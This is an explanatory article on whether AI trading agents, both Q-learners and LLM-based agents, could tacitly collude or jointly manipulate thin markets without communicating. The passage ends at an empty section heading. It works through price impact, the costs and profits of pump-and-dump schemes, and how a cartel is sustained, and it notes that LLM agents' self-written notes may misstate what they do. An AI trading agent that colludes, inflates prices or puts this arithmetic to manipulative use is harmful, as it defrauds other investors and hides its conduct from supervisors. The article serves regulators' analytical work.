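# How AI trading agents could jointly manipulate thinly traded markets without communicating

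## Markets, manipulation and learning agents: the basics

Algorithmic trading is the buying and selling of financial assets by computer programs. For most of the field's history, these programs followed rules that people wrote in advance. Some newer programs use reinforcement learning, a branch of artificial intelligence, to work out their own strategies from the profits and losses on their trades. Economists and regulators have begun to ask whether several such programs, run by rival firms, could jointly distort prices without being instructed to and without exchanging messages. Thin markets are a particular concern because they have so little trading that a small order moves the price a long way.

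A hypothetical case shows the difficulty. Two firms each use a trading agent to trade shares in the same small company. Based on public information, the shares are worth about $10. Over two weeks the price rises to $13 without any news about the company, and in the third week it falls back to $10. Both agents bought early in the rise and sold near the top, so both firms made money at the expense of investors who bought because the price was rising. Investigators read the firms' e-mails, chat logs and code and find no contact between them. Each developer gave its agent only the goal of maximising profit.

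Several explanations fit these facts, and some are innocent. Anyone judging the case should first ask how much money it would take to move this stock by $3. The next questions are about the agents. Would two programs that learn from profit come to hold back their trading for each other's benefit, or to push a price up and sell into the rise together? Would they still do so if separate teams had built them differently? If they did act together, did each punish the other for deviating, or had they only learned the same behaviour? The answers affect which laws the conduct breaks, what records could prove it, and what an exchange or a firm could have done to prevent it.

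### How a price forms

The fundamental value of an asset is what it will turn out to be worth, which may differ from its current price. Most research on learning agents in trading takes its account of how prices move toward fundamental value from *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (Kyle, 1985). Kyle's model has three kinds of participant: an informed trader who knows the fundamental value, noise traders who buy and sell for reasons unrelated to it, and a market maker who sets the price and takes the other side of everyone's orders.

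Trading happens in two steps. The informed trader and the noise traders submit their orders at the same moment, x shares and u shares, with sales counting as negative. The market maker then sees only the total order flow, y = x + u, and cannot tell who ordered what. It sets the price

p = λy,

where p is the distance of the price from the asset's expected value. The number λ (lambda) is the price impact: how far each share of net buying moves the price.

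Both sides of the market help to determine λ. Suppose the informed trader knows that the asset is worth v more than expected. Noise orders average out to zero, so an order of x shares should move the price by λx and earn (v − λx)x. That profit is greatest at x = v/(2λ); beyond this point, the extra shares cost more in worse prices than they bring in. The market maker, for its part, sets the price equal to its best estimate of the value given the order flow. Only one λ satisfies both conditions:

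λ = σ_v / (2σ_u),

where σ_v is the standard deviation of the asset's value and σ_u that of the noise traders' orders. Price impact is high when insiders may know a lot and when few other people trade.

If the small company's value has a standard deviation of $1 around $10, and noise orders have a standard deviation of 5,000 shares a day, then λ is $0.0001 per share and a purchase of 5,000 shares raises the price by 50 cents. With a hundred times as much noise trading, the same purchase would raise it by half a cent. A trader who knows the shares are worth $11 buys 5,000 of them, pays $10.50 a share on average and expects to make $2,500. The market maker breaks even on average, so this profit comes from the noise traders.

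The market maker cannot tell which traders have inside knowledge. This is important for manipulation because a purchase by someone who knows nothing moves the price as far as a purchase of the same size by an insider.

Real exchanges are more complicated. Most run a continuous order book, which processes each order the instant it arrives (Aldridge, 2026, *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*). High-frequency trading firms have largely taken over the market maker's job. A single λ summarizes how such a market responds to orders over some period, and it can change from one hour to the next.

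### Ways to manipulate a price

The oldest way to move a price dishonestly is to lie about the asset. Other methods put misleading orders or trades into the market. The US statute applied by the CFTC, the American derivatives regulator, defines spoofing as bidding or offering with the intent to cancel before execution. A spoofer who wants to sell might place large buy orders, wait for others to raise their bids, sell to them and then cancel the buy orders. Layering is a variant that uses several such orders at once. King & Spalding's *Spoofing US Law and Enforcement* defines wash trading as entering transactions that look like purchases and sales but carry no market risk and leave the trader's position unchanged, for instance by trading with oneself.

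In trade-based manipulation, the manipulator moves the price only by buying and selling, with real orders, real counterparties and its own money at risk. In the example above, an uninformed trader who buys 5,000 shares at $10.50 loses 50 cents a share when it sells them, because its own sale pushes the price back to $10. Allen and Gale (1992), in *Stock-Price Manipulation*, showed that such a trader can still profit when other investors think it may be informed, because they then have a reason to read its purchases as good news.

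A manipulator can also profit from investors who chase trends. These positive-feedback investors buy because the price has risen and sell because it has fallen, so pushing the price up attracts buyers to whom the manipulator can then sell. This is called a pump and dump. Many such schemes rely on false claims about the company, but the invented case follows the same pattern without any.

An exchange's own data would help narrow that case down. Large orders cancelled just before execution would point to spoofing, and trades with the same owner on both sides would point to wash trading. If neither appears, the activity could still be trade-based manipulation or ordinary speculation, and individual orders may look the same in both.

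### Explicit collusion, tacit collusion and herding

Rivals collude explicitly when they agree, in a meeting or by message, to stop competing. They collude tacitly when they get the results of a cartel without any agreement or message, each responding to what it sees in the market. Traders herd when they act alike, perhaps because they use the same data or software, but none of them gains from the others' restraint.

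Adding a second informed trader to Kyle's market shows what restraint means in trading. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) gives formulas for the orders two such traders would place. The table applies them to the small stock on a day when both firms know it is worth $11. It holds λ fixed at its level when the two compete, about $0.000094 per share.

| Conduct | A's order (shares) | B's order (shares) | A's expected profit | B's expected profit |
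|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each maximises its own current profit | 3,536 | 3,536 | $1,179 | $1,179 |
| Both act as one firm | 2,652 | 2,652 | $1,326 | $1,326 |
| A breaks ranks, B holds back | 3,977 | 2,652 | $1,492 | $994 |

The top row is the competitive benchmark, the one-period Nash equilibrium, in which neither firm can gain by changing only its own order. The middle row is the cartel benchmark, in which the firms trade less, keep the price further below $11 and each earn an eighth more. The bottom row shows why this is hard to sustain. A can make another $166 that day by ordering more, which reduces B's profit.

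B could deter A from breaking ranks by responding in a way that makes it unprofitable. If B went back to competitive trading for good, A would give up $147 on every later day like this one. When orders are visible, a firm that values profit in the next period at more than about 53 per cent of the same profit now would prefer to hold back. The firms don't have to communicate for this calculation to work.

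Researchers disagree on whether the definition of collusion should require punishment. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, call an outcome collusive if traders earn more than in the competitive benchmark by trading less aggressively, and if each could make a short-term gain at the others' expense by deviating. Tran and Yu also require that someone punish the deviation. Two agents that trade less aggressively because they learned badly therefore count as colluding under the first definition but not the second. Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to using the word "collusion" at all, arguing that it means a secret agreement and that Dou and colleagues themselves rule out any agreement or intent.

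Brown has a point about ordinary usage, and it will matter in court, but economists have a different purpose. Counterparties get the same bad price whether or not the firms agreed on it, and how the firms made their profits cannot be inferred from those profits alone. The stricter test is more useful for a supervisor because the remedies differ. A supervisor would need to break the link between agents that keep each other in line, but improve the learning of agents that share a learning fault.

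Herding could also produce the price path of the invented case. If both agents had learned from the same historical data to buy on a certain pattern and sell when it faded, they would buy and sell together, and the price would rise and fall. But each would have done better without the other, whose purchases raised the price it paid. Trading records may not be enough to distinguish this from tacit collusion. A deviation test can, at least in principle, by forcing one agent to depart from its strategy in a copy of the market and measuring how the other responds.

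The table also shows a limit of the analogy with ordinary cartels. Firms that restrain their trading on information move the price less than competitors would, whereas the agents in the invented case moved it more. A joint pump and dump is harder to coordinate than restraint because the agents must buy together and later sell together, and each has an incentive to sell just before the other. Evidence that agents can jointly restrain their trading is therefore not evidence that they can carry out a joint pump and dump.

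### How a trading agent learns

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a reward after each and comes to favour those that brought the highest rewards. For a trading agent, the reward is profit. Q-learning, which much of the research on algorithmic collusion uses, does this with a table that has a row for each situation, or state, and a column for each action. Each entry, called a Q-value, is the agent's estimate of the total profit, present and future, from taking that action in that state.

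In the simulations of Dou and colleagues, an agent's action is the size of its order. The state consists of the last period's price, the last period's fundamental value and the current fundamental value. Each agent tracks only states, its own actions and its own profits, and has no information about whom it is trading against.

After each period the agent corrects one entry, for the state s it was in and the action a it took:

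new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [profit + ρ × highest Q in the next state]

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the agent gives its latest experience relative to all earlier experience. The discount factor ρ sets how much weight it gives future rewards relative to immediate ones.

Suppose an agent with α = 0.1 and ρ = 0.95 has an entry of $20,000 for "buy 2,650 shares" in today's state. It buys the shares and makes $1,300, and the best entry in the next state is $21,000. The term in brackets is then 1,300 + 0.95 × 21,000 = $21,250, and the new entry is 0.9 × 20,000 + 0.1 × 21,250 = $20,125. All other entries stay the same. Each later correction to this entry reduces the weight of today's result, from 10 per cent now to about 3.5 per cent after ten more corrections.

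If noise traders happen to buy heavily on the same day, the price overshoots and the agent loses $700 instead. The bracket is then $19,250 and the new entry is $19,925. If another order size in that row has an entry of $19,950, it now looks better, and the agent will switch to it because of bad luck alone. It then stops collecting the evidence that would correct the mistake. Dou and colleagues call this over-pruning bias and trace one of their two routes to collusion to it. The bias affects aggressive orders most, because their results vary most.

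The safeguard is exploration. With some probability, the agent ignores its table and picks an action at random. Otherwise it exploits, taking the action with the highest entry. Designers usually let the probability of exploring shrink towards zero as the estimates improve. When several agents learn at once, collusion can emerge only once they mostly exploit what they have learned. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) points out, for firms that set prices, that restraint cannot be the best response to a rival that acts at random, because such a rival does not punish anyone.

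Learning is also slow. An agent that distinguishes 30 price levels, and five fundamental values in each of two periods, has 750 states (30 × 5 × 5). With 15 possible order sizes, its table has 11,250 entries, and the agent updates only one of them each period. Tran and Yu trained their Q-learners for millions of periods. A firm would have to do most of this training in a simulator before its agent traded real money.

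Two agents using tables of this kind could coordinate through the last period's price, which both see and both have moved. If B traded heavily yesterday, the price moved further than usual, so A is in a different row of its table today, where a different order may look best. A's behaviour then depends on B's, with the market price as the only channel between them. This channel works poorly in a noisy market. In the example in the table above, A's departure from the coordinated strategy adds about 1,300 shares to the order flow, while the noise has a standard deviation of 5,000.

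Goldstein's *AI Trading in Financial Markets* calls this basic version of the method reactive, since the agent only adjusts to outcomes that have already occurred. A planning agent also predicts how its actions will change later market conditions. The distinction matters for the invented case, in which an agent must buy at rising prices in order to sell next week. In the simulations in Dou's *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (2026), the agents that discovered how to inflate bubbles and unwind them together had planning modules.

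### Agents built on language models

A firm might instead hand its trading to a large language model (LLM), a program trained on vast amounts of text to generate text. Each period, the LLM trader in Tran and Yu's study receives a plain-language description of the market, the goal of maximising total profit, the record of up to 30 past periods and a short note it wrote to itself the period before. It returns an order and a new note. Tran and Yu do not mention competition, collusion or punishment in the instructions.

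A Q-learner starts with a table of arbitrary numbers and learns only by trading, whereas an LLM starts with what it absorbed from its training text, which presumably includes a good deal about markets and cartels. The LLM can therefore act sensibly or foolishly from the first period. Unless someone trains it further, its profits and losses are added to the record it reads but do not change the model itself. Developers can also train an LLM by reinforcement learning, in which case rewards do change the model and the two kinds of agent become harder to tell apart.

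The notes that LLM agents write need careful reading, because they may not match what the agents do. In Tran and Yu's pricing experiments, most of the LLM agents that wrote about price wars never waged one. An investigator may still learn more from the notes than from a Q-table, which contains only numbers.

Results for Q-learners do not carry over to LLM agents, or vice versa. In *Ex Machina* (2026), Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues tested both as investors deciding whether to withdraw their money from a simulated mutual fund. The Q-learners coordinated well but withdrew too much when there was a risk of default, while the LLM investors held differing beliefs and coordinated less. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), Keppo, Li, Tsoukalas and colleagues paired a Q-learner with an LLM in a pricing game, and the two did not sustain collusion.

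### Theory, simulation and live markets

Almost everything known about learning agents that coordinate their trading comes from mathematical models and computer simulations. Dou and colleagues present their study as a proof of concept and caution that the AI trading systems in use may not rely on Q-learning alone. They do report signs of adoption, such as the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approving a Nasdaq order type that uses reinforcement learning, but an order type is far more limited than an autonomous speculator.

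Goldstein is more confident about carrying the results over to real markets. He argues that human subjects may behave differently in a laboratory, but an algorithm will not. Even if he is right, the market in the experiments differs from a real one. As Tran and Yu acknowledge of their own experiments, Kyle's market leaves out order books, inventories, multiple assets and traders with different horizons, any of which could make coordination easier or harder.

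There is field evidence from a related activity, retail pricing. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* describes a study by Assad and colleagues of German petrol stations that adopted pricing algorithms, where margins rose gradually over a couple of years. Petrol stations post prices that every rival can read, so their market is much easier to monitor than a noisy stock.

Gary Gensler, a former chair of the SEC, has remarked that machines in high-frequency trading already behave cooperatively without human input. Dou and colleagues cite his remark but don't point to a particular case. As of October 2026, Dou and colleagues, Goldstein, and Tran and Yu report no confirmed instance of learning agents jointly manipulating a live market. This offers little reassurance because, as Goldstein notes, researchers have no data on which market participants use which algorithms, so they could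 hardly have found one.

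## Estimating how cheaply a thin market can be moved

A supervisor can use ordinary trading data to estimate roughly how much money it would take to push the two firms' $10 stock up by $3, without knowing anything about the agents. This estimate covers only the cost of moving the price. Profiting from the move is harder, because whoever bought the shares must also sell them.

### Measuring price impact

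The simplest method treats impact as linear, as Kyle did. An analyst divides the trading day into short intervals and calculates net buying in each, which is purchases at the sellers' asking price minus sales at the buyers' bid. The analyst then fits a straight line relating price changes to net buying, and the slope of that line is λ.

If a share costs $2.00 and its λ is $0.00001, a trader who buys 20,000 shares in small pieces pushes the price up by 20 cents, or 10 per cent. The first shares cost $2.00 and the last $2.20, so the trader pays $2.10 on average and about $42,000 in all. (In Kyle's market all orders execute together, so the trader would pay the final price for every share.) In a market 100 times deeper, the same 10 per cent rise takes 2 million shares and about $4.2 million.

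The fitted slope can be misleading. Some traders buy because the price is already rising, which makes λ look larger than it is. The slope also averages over busy and quiet hours, and it is fitted mostly to small orders, whereas the supervisor is asking about a large one.

For large orders, researchers have found that impact grows more slowly than the order does. *Market Impact in a Latent Order Book* (2018) gives the usual formula, known as the square-root law:

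I = Yσ√(Q/V)

Here I is the average percentage change in price while the order executes, Q is the number of shares in the order, V is the number of shares traded in a day, σ is the price's daily volatility, and Y is a constant that the analyst estimates from data. Under this rule, an order four times as large moves the price only twice as far.

The most thorough test is in Sato and Kanazawa (2024), *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?* They used every order on the Tokyo Stock Exchange from 2012 to 2019, with data identifying the trading account behind each one. Because large investors usually split an order into many small ones, they treated successive market orders in the same direction from one account as a single large order. Across 2,299 stock datasets, price impact grew with order size to the power of 0.489 on average. An exact square root would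 be 0.5, and they used simulations to attribute the difference to a small bias in the estimation method. *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact* (2026) reports the same pattern for Apple shares.

These are heavily traded stocks. Sato and Kanazawa left out any stock with fewer than 100,000 of these large orders in the period, which excludes the thinly traded companies that worry a supervisor here. *The Inelastic Market Hypothesis* (2021) reports that the law also held for Bitcoin in 2013, when market makers competed much less. That is the nearest thing to a test in a less developed market, but applying the law to a stock that trades a few times an hour is still an extrapolation.

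Suppose 20,000 of the $2 shares change hands on a normal day and daily volatility is 12 per cent. With Y at 0.84, the Tokyo average, the two rules happen to give the same estimate for an order of 20,000 shares, but different estimates for smaller or larger orders.

| Shares bought | Multiple of daily volume | Price rise, linear rule | Price rise, square-root rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.25 | 2.5% | 5% |
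| 20,000 | 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 80,000 | 4 | 40% | 20% |

An analyst who relies on the linear rule may therefore underestimate how much a modest order moves the price and overestimate how much a very large one does. The square-root rule may also fail for very small orders, where Sato and Kanazawa expect impact to be linear. *Market Impact in a Latent Order Book* calls the square-root rule a first approximation, because real impact also depends on how the trader spreads the order over time.

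To estimate the size of order needed for a given rise, the analyst turns the formula round:

Q = V × (I / Yσ)²

Squaring makes the estimate sensitive to Y and to volatility, so it is accurate only to about an order of magnitude. The Apple study estimates Y at about 0.7, or 0.34 after correcting for the way it reconstructs large orders from anonymous data. Raising the price of the $2 share by 10 per cent takes 28,000 shares at the first value and 120,000 at the second. Similarly, if two stocks have equal volume but one has half the volatility, that one takes four times as many shares to move by the same percentage.

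When only daily prices and volumes are available, analysts often use the illiquidity measure that the economist Yakov Amihud proposed in 2002. For each day, they divide the percentage price change, ignoring its sign, by the dollar value of trading, and then average the results over many days. If the $2 share moves 9.6 per cent up or down on a typical day with $40,000 of trading, its illiquidity is 0.24 per cent per $1,000 of trading.

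Amihud's measure is easy to compute but can be distorted easily. It uses total trading, not net buying, and it can't separate the effect of trades from the effect of news. If the company publishes its results and the price jumps 20 per cent on $5,000 of trading, that day scores 4 per cent per $1,000, and one such day in a month of 20 trading days nearly doubles the average. Wash trades lower the measure because they inflate volume, which makes the market look deeper than it is. The ratio is undefined on days without any trading, which are often the days when the market is thinnest. The measure is therefore better for ranking thousands of stocks by vulnerability than for estimating what it would cost to move one of them.

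None of these estimates shows wrongdoing. The $2 share has daily volatility of 12 per cent, so it will rise by 10 per cent on many ordinary days. *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket* (2026) uses a price-impact measure to study a betting exchange. It treats impact as a normal part of trading and does not infer intent from a price movement.

### What one trader earns

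The trader in the $2 share now owns 20,000 shares, and the price is $2.20. If it sells them in small pieces, the price falls back to $2.00 and it receives $2.10 a share on average. That returns the $42,000 it spent, so it only breaks even before fees. *Stock Market Manipulations* (Aggarwal and Wu, 2006) calls this the unraveling problem.

The result changes if other investors buy because they saw the price rise. Suppose these followers buy 30,000 shares before the trader sells. They lift the price from $2.20 to $2.50. The trader then sells its 20,000 shares at prices from $2.50 down to $2.30, receives $48,000 and makes $6,000. In general,

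profit = λ × trader's shares × followers' shares,

which here is 0.00001 × 20,000 × 30,000. The first two terms multiply to 20 cents, the rise that the trader itself caused, so it earns 20 cents for every share the followers buy. When the followers eventually sell, the price returns to $2.00 and they have lost $6,000 between them.

In the market 100 times deeper, the trader must buy 2 million shares to cause the same 20-cent rise. If the followers again buy 30,000 shares, the trader again makes $6,000, but it spends $4.2 million instead of $42,000. The return falls from 14 per cent to 0.14 per cent, and gains or losses from ordinary price movements on so large a holding would be much larger than the $6,000. A thin market makes the price cheap to move, but the profit has to come from followers, or from some unevenness in the market that makes the trader's selling move the price less than its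 buying did.

The same arithmetic gives a first estimate for the two firms. The $10 stock had a λ of $0.0001 per share, so raising its price by $3 takes 30,000 shares of net buying, worth about $345,000. The agents could have done only part of that buying. If each bought 5,000 shares and trend-chasing investors bought the other 20,000, the agents spent about $105,000 in total, which even a small trading firm could easily afford, and could have made $20,000 between them.

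Chance could also have caused much of the price rise. Noise orders in that stock have a standard deviation of 5,000 shares a day, which adds up to about 15,800 shares over ten trading days. If λ stayed constant and the impact lasted, noise alone would raise the price by $3 or more in about one in 35 two-week periods. A supervisor who watches several hundred such stocks should expect to see such rises regularly.

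### When a round trip can pay

The example assumed that purchases and sales have equal and lasting effects on the price. Huberman and Stanzl (2004), in *Price Manipulation and Quasi-Arbitrage*, asked what happens without that assumption. They define a round trip as a series of trades that leaves the trader with the same holding of the asset it started with. Price manipulation is a round trip with a positive expected profit. Their trader knows nothing about the asset's value and only understands how orders move prices. Unlike a legal definition, theirs does not consider intent.

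Their main result is that permanent impact, the part of a price change that does not fade, must be linear in order size if it depends only on order size and stays the same over time. Otherwise a trader could earn unlimited expected profits from round trips, buying and selling equal amounts, with risk that becomes negligible relative to those profits.

A calculation with the $2 share shows why. Suppose the square-root rule applied to each order separately and the price changes were permanent. An order for 20,000 shares would move the price by 20 cents, and one for 1,250 shares by 5 cents. Sixteen purchases of 1,250 shares would then raise the price to $2.80 at an average cost of about $2.43 a share, while a single sale of all 20,000 would bring in $2.60 a share. The trader would make $3,500 even if no one followed. A market could not last long on those terms, because everyone would make the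 same trades.

Actual markets show square-root impact, so one of the assumptions must fail. Part of the impact fades, and Huberman and Stanzl allow this temporary part to be nonlinear. The evidence for the square-root law also comes from the total impact of orders split into pieces, so it does not imply that each piece has its own square-root impact. Gatheral (2010), in *No-dynamic-arbitrage and market impact*, showed that the shape of the impact and the way it fades constrain each other. For example, if impact fades exponentially, only linear impact prevents round trips from being profitable on average. Analysts can use these results to check an estimated impact model. If it implies free profits, the model is more likely to be wrong than the profits are to be real.

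Huberman and Stanzl showed that an uninformed trader cannot make a profitable round trip in Kyle's model, contrary to an earlier conjecture by the economist Fischer Black. Something outside that model must therefore account for how manipulators make money, and researchers have proposed several explanations.

In Allen and Gale's model, an uninformed buyer can profit because others think it may be informed. Huberman and Stanzl note that the model limits how much anyone can trade, which is why this opportunity doesn't destroy the market. Aggarwal and Wu add a group of investors they call information seekers, who know nothing about the company and try to infer it from prices, volumes and rumours. These investors make prices more accurate when no manipulator is present, but when one is, they compete for its shares and so raise its profit.

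A manipulator can also profit if purchases move the price more than sales do. *Stock Price Manipulation, Market Microstructure and Asymmetric Information* (Allen and Gorton, 1991) describes a market in which people who buy for reasons unrelated to information can choose when to trade, and they cluster together to avoid trading against insiders. At other times, a purchase is more likely than a sale to come from an insider, so it moves the price further. If sales of the $2 share had half the effect of purchases, the trader could sell its 20,000 shares at an average of $2.15 and make $1,000 without followers.

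The rules of a trading venue can create unevenness too. Aggarwal and Wu recount that in August 2004 Citigroup placed orders within two minutes to sell €11 billion of about 200 eurozone government bonds. The trading system required dealers to keep quoting prices within a narrow band, so their quotes could not fall fast enough. Citigroup later bought back €4 billion of the bonds and netted €15 million. These bonds were among the most liquid assets in Europe, so depth does not protect a market whose rules slow price changes.

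Some followers may also be forced to trade, such as funds that use a published formula to hold less of an asset when its recent volatility rises. Nicolai and Risteska (2025), in *Dynamic Arbitrage from Price-Based Risk Constraints*, show that a market can satisfy Huberman and Stanzl's condition and still allow a profitable round trip, because a trader who disturbs the price can profit from the trades this forces such funds to make. In their baseline calculation, a market is safe only while the funds' holdings stay below about a sixth of one day's trading volume. When the holdings equal a full day's volume, the market fails their test in two thirds of the simulated conditions. These figures come from a calibrated model, not observed attacks, but they suggest that a supervisor should check how much of a stock's trading follows fixed rules.

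### What human schemes have earned

Aggarwal and Wu collected 142 manipulation cases from the SEC's litigation releases between January 1990 and October 2001. About 48 per cent involved over-the-counter stocks, which small companies issue and which trade outside the main exchanges, while 2 per cent involved stocks on the New York Stock Exchange. More than half involved penny stocks with very little trading. In nearly 85 per cent of the cases the manipulators pushed the price up, which fits with how hard it is to short small stocks.

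The researchers had enough price data for 51 to 61 stocks, depending on the test. They split each manipulation period in half, assuming that the manipulators bought in the first half and sold in the second. Prices rose by 221 per cent on average from before the scheme to the first half, rose by a further 174 per cent from the first half to the second, and fell by 27 per cent afterwards. The unraveling problem evidently did not stop these manipulators. Stocks with more trading rose further over the whole scheme, as one would expect if followers supply the profit. The median scheme lasted 202 days, so a two-week rise would be fast by comparison.

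Few of the schemes relied on trading alone. Manipulators spread rumours in 56 per cent of the cases and used wash trades or accounts in other people's names in 40 per cent. They bought and then sold in the market in 55 per cent, often alongside other methods. In one case, executives and a promoter of WAMEX Holdings drove its shares from $1.375 to $22 and made more than $24 million, using prearranged block trades and false statements about funding. A program that only buys and sells has fewer ways to attract followers, so returns of this size are a poor guide to what it could earn.

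The sample also contains only people whom the SEC caught. Aggarwal and Wu note that trades are easier to hide in liquid stocks, so the cases may exaggerate how concentrated manipulation is in thin ones. Thinness alone also did not make manipulation common. The Nasdaq's small-company market had only two cases in almost twelve years, which they attribute to its stricter disclosure and trading rules.

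Manipulation is easier to observe in cryptocurrency markets because the organisers recruit followers in public. In *The Anatomy of a Cryptocurrency Pump-and-Dump Scheme*, Xu and Livshits (2018) traced 412 pumps organised by groups on the messaging service Telegram between June 2018 and February 2019. The organisers buy a coin quietly, announce its name at a set time and sell to the members who rush to buy it. Half of the coins had a total market value below 100 bitcoin, about $570,000 at the period's average price.

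Xu and Livshits describe one pump in detail. On 14 November 2018, at least four channels, the largest with over 12,000 members, announced a dormant coin called BVB. The price more than tripled, peaked after 18 seconds, and fell below its starting point within three and a half minutes. The whole episode took only about $6,000 of purchases. One channel didn't announce the coin until the price was at its peak. From two days before the announcement to an hour after it, buyers initiated trades in 1.62 million coins and sellers in only 1.22 million. Xu and Livshits infer from this difference that many investors were stuck with coins they would not sell at the low price.

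By the study's estimate, the organisers of 348 pumps with price data made about $1.1 million in total, an average return of 18 per cent. The table breaks this down by exchange, with bitcoin converted to dollars at the study's average price of $5,715.

| Exchange | Trading volume in 30 days | Pumps | Organisers' return | Profit per pump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binance | $21.7 billion | 51 | 15% | $16,700 |
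| Bittrex | $1.2 billion | 15 | 7% | $350 |
| Yobit | $798 million | 102 | 52% | $310 |
| Cryptopia | $108 million | 180 | 57% | $1,400 |

Returns were highest on the two smallest exchanges, but three quarters of the money came from Binance, by far the largest. A small market is cheap to move but has few followers to sell to. The estimates assume that the organisers bought everything before the announcement and sold all the coins that others bought as the price rose, so they probably overstate the trading profit. They also leave out the organisers' other income. *Real-Time Machine Learning Detection of Telegram-Based Pump-and-Dump Schemes* (Bolz, Patsias and colleagues, 2024), which identified 2,079 past pumps, reports that groups sell subscribers early access to inside information.

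Newer work describes much the same schemes. *PumpSense* (2026) summarises studies that found price spikes of more than 60 per cent within minutes, profits concentrated among organisers and early participants, and losses for most retail traders. *Don't You Know, Pump it Up! Investigating Cryptocurrency Manipulation in Telegram-Driven Activity* (2026) stresses that the schemes need many participants to generate enough volume to attract new investors. Trading agents that exchange no messages and make no announcements would have to attract those investors through the price alone.

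### Prediction markets

A prediction market trades contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens, so a contract's price is an estimate of the event's probability. A manipulator in such a market may care more about the price than about profit. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) cites a French national's $45 million bet on Donald Trump in 2024, which temporarily raised his odds on the exchange Polymarket, though the bettor may simply have expected Trump to win. The paper simulates how a large, biased trader affects a market in which others partly follow the price.

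*How manipulable are prediction markets?* (2025) models what happens after such a trade moves the price. Later traders who think the new price is too high push it partway back, and the reversal slows as the price nears its original level. Some of the effect can last because other traders learn from the distorted price. The model implies that markets are harder to manipulate when they have more traders and when those traders have less to learn from the price.

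Another scheme needs no followers. Polymarket offers five-minute contracts on whether a cryptocurrency's price will go up or down, and until August 2026 it settled them on a single price reading. A trader holding a contract settled this way can profit by moving the underlying price at the moment of settlement, even if the trades that move it lose money. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that traders made $8.2 million in the manipulated cycles and broke even in the rest. Hedging, the obvious innocent explanation, fits the data badly because a dealer covering its risk would trade gradually over the five minutes and would have almost nothing left to cover once one side was nearly certain to win.

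On 7 August 2026, Polymarket began settling contracts on an average price, and from 14 August it averaged over the last 60 seconds. The signs of manipulation then largely disappeared. The episode shows that a supervisor who bases an estimate on one market can miss the motive entirely. The round trip in the $2 share may lose money while a contract tied to the share's price earns many times that loss.

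### What limits the gain

The trader in the $2 share made $6,000, before trading costs, by buying and selling $90,000 of stock. If the gap between the bid and asking prices is 10 cents, the trader loses 5 cents on each of the 40,000 shares it trades, or $2,000, and needs followers to buy 10,000 shares to break even. Commissions and temporary price impact increase the number of shares followers must buy.

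The gains are also small. The Telegram organisers made roughly $3,300 a pump, so they had to repeat the exercise constantly, and in 35 per cent of cases they returned to a coin that had already been pumped on the same exchange. A firm, however, can run the same agent in hundreds of stocks at little extra cost, so a profit too small to interest a human manipulator could still be large enough to shape what an agent learns.

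Arbitrageurs trade against prices they think are wrong. They reduce the trader's gain when they have their own view of what the asset is worth. Each share they sell during the rise cancels one that a follower buys, so if they sell 10,000 of the $2 shares, the trader's profit falls from $6,000 to $4,000. Xu and Livshits found that a coin's price often differed between exchanges during a pump, which arbitrageurs can exploit. But Aggarwal and Wu's information seekers are also arbitrageurs, and they increase the trader's gain because they judge the asset's value from its price. Small companies that few analysts follow probably attract more information seekers than arbitrageurs with their own view, and short selling their shares is often difficult or expensive.

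Selling the shares is the hardest part. The $6,000 profit depends on trend-chasing investors holding their shares while the trader sells. But these investors also sell when the price falls, and the trader's own sales make it fall. If half of them sell first, the profit halves. With two agents, each also faces the risk that the other will sell first.

A Chinese case described by Aggarwal and Wu shows how this problem grows with size. Manipulators used about 5.4 billion renminbi, then worth some $650 million, to push up the shares of China Venture Capital in 1999 and 2000, and at one point controlled more than half of the company. The price rose from 10 renminbi to 84, then fell to 15 when the scheme collapsed. The principal manipulator made between 110 and 169 million renminbi, only 2 to 3 per cent of the money involved.

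Trading halts exploit the same weakness. When an exchange pauses trading after a sharp rise, followers have time to look for a reason, and the manipulator can't sell while they do. A halt would stop something like the 18-second BVB pump but is much less likely to catch a slow one. The invented $10 stock rose by 30 per cent over ten trading days, or less than 3 per cent a day. It normally moves about 5 per cent a day, so no single day's rise would look unusual.

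## Judging whether learning agents will hold back their trading together

Whether two informed traders can keep holding back depends on how much each would gain by trading more while the other still holds back, as firm A did in the earlier table for the $10 stock. The formulas behind that table are simplest when the asset's value and the noise traders' orders both have a standard deviation of 1. Price impact under competition is then λ = √2/3, or about 0.471.

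Let a trader's intensity, β, be the number of shares it orders for each unit by which the asset's value exceeds expectations. With λ fixed, Tran and Yu give trader A's expected profit as

β_A × [1 − λ(β_A + β_B)].

If each trader maximises its own profit and takes the other's intensity as given, each chooses 1/(3λ), or 0.71, and earns 0.236. If they maximise their joint profit, each chooses 1/(4λ), or 0.53, and earns 0.265, 9/8 as much. But if B stays at 0.53, A does best by choosing 0.80, which earns it 0.298 and leaves B with 0.199.

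Suppose, as before, that B always notices and competes for ever afterwards. A gains 0.033 once and gives up 0.029 in every later period. If A values the next period's profit at δ times the same profit now, and discounts later periods at the same rate, those losses are worth 0.029 × δ/(1 − δ) today. A therefore does better by holding back if

δ ≥ (0.298 − 0.265)/(0.298 − 0.236) = 9/17 ≈ 0.53.

An agent that trades many times a day barely discounts the profit from its next trade, so discounting alone would rarely stop it from holding back.

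This calculation makes restraint look easier than it is because it holds λ fixed, so the market maker does not react to the cartel and bears the cost of it. If the market maker learns how the cartel trades and resets λ, each member's best intensity falls to 0.50 and its profit to 0.25, only 6 per cent above the competitive level. The required δ rises to about 0.69, assuming that λ stays at its new level on the day A deviates.

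The calculation also assumes that B can see A cheat, but noise largely hides A's extra buying. When the asset's value is one standard deviation above expectations, the extra buying equals just 0.27 of a standard deviation of the noise. If B treated any order flow more than one standard deviation above the cartel's expected level as cheating, it would punish A after 16 per cent of honest periods and 23 per cent of dishonest ones. A has little reason to stay honest when doing so lowers its risk of punishment by only about seven percentage points.

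### An experiment with learning speculators

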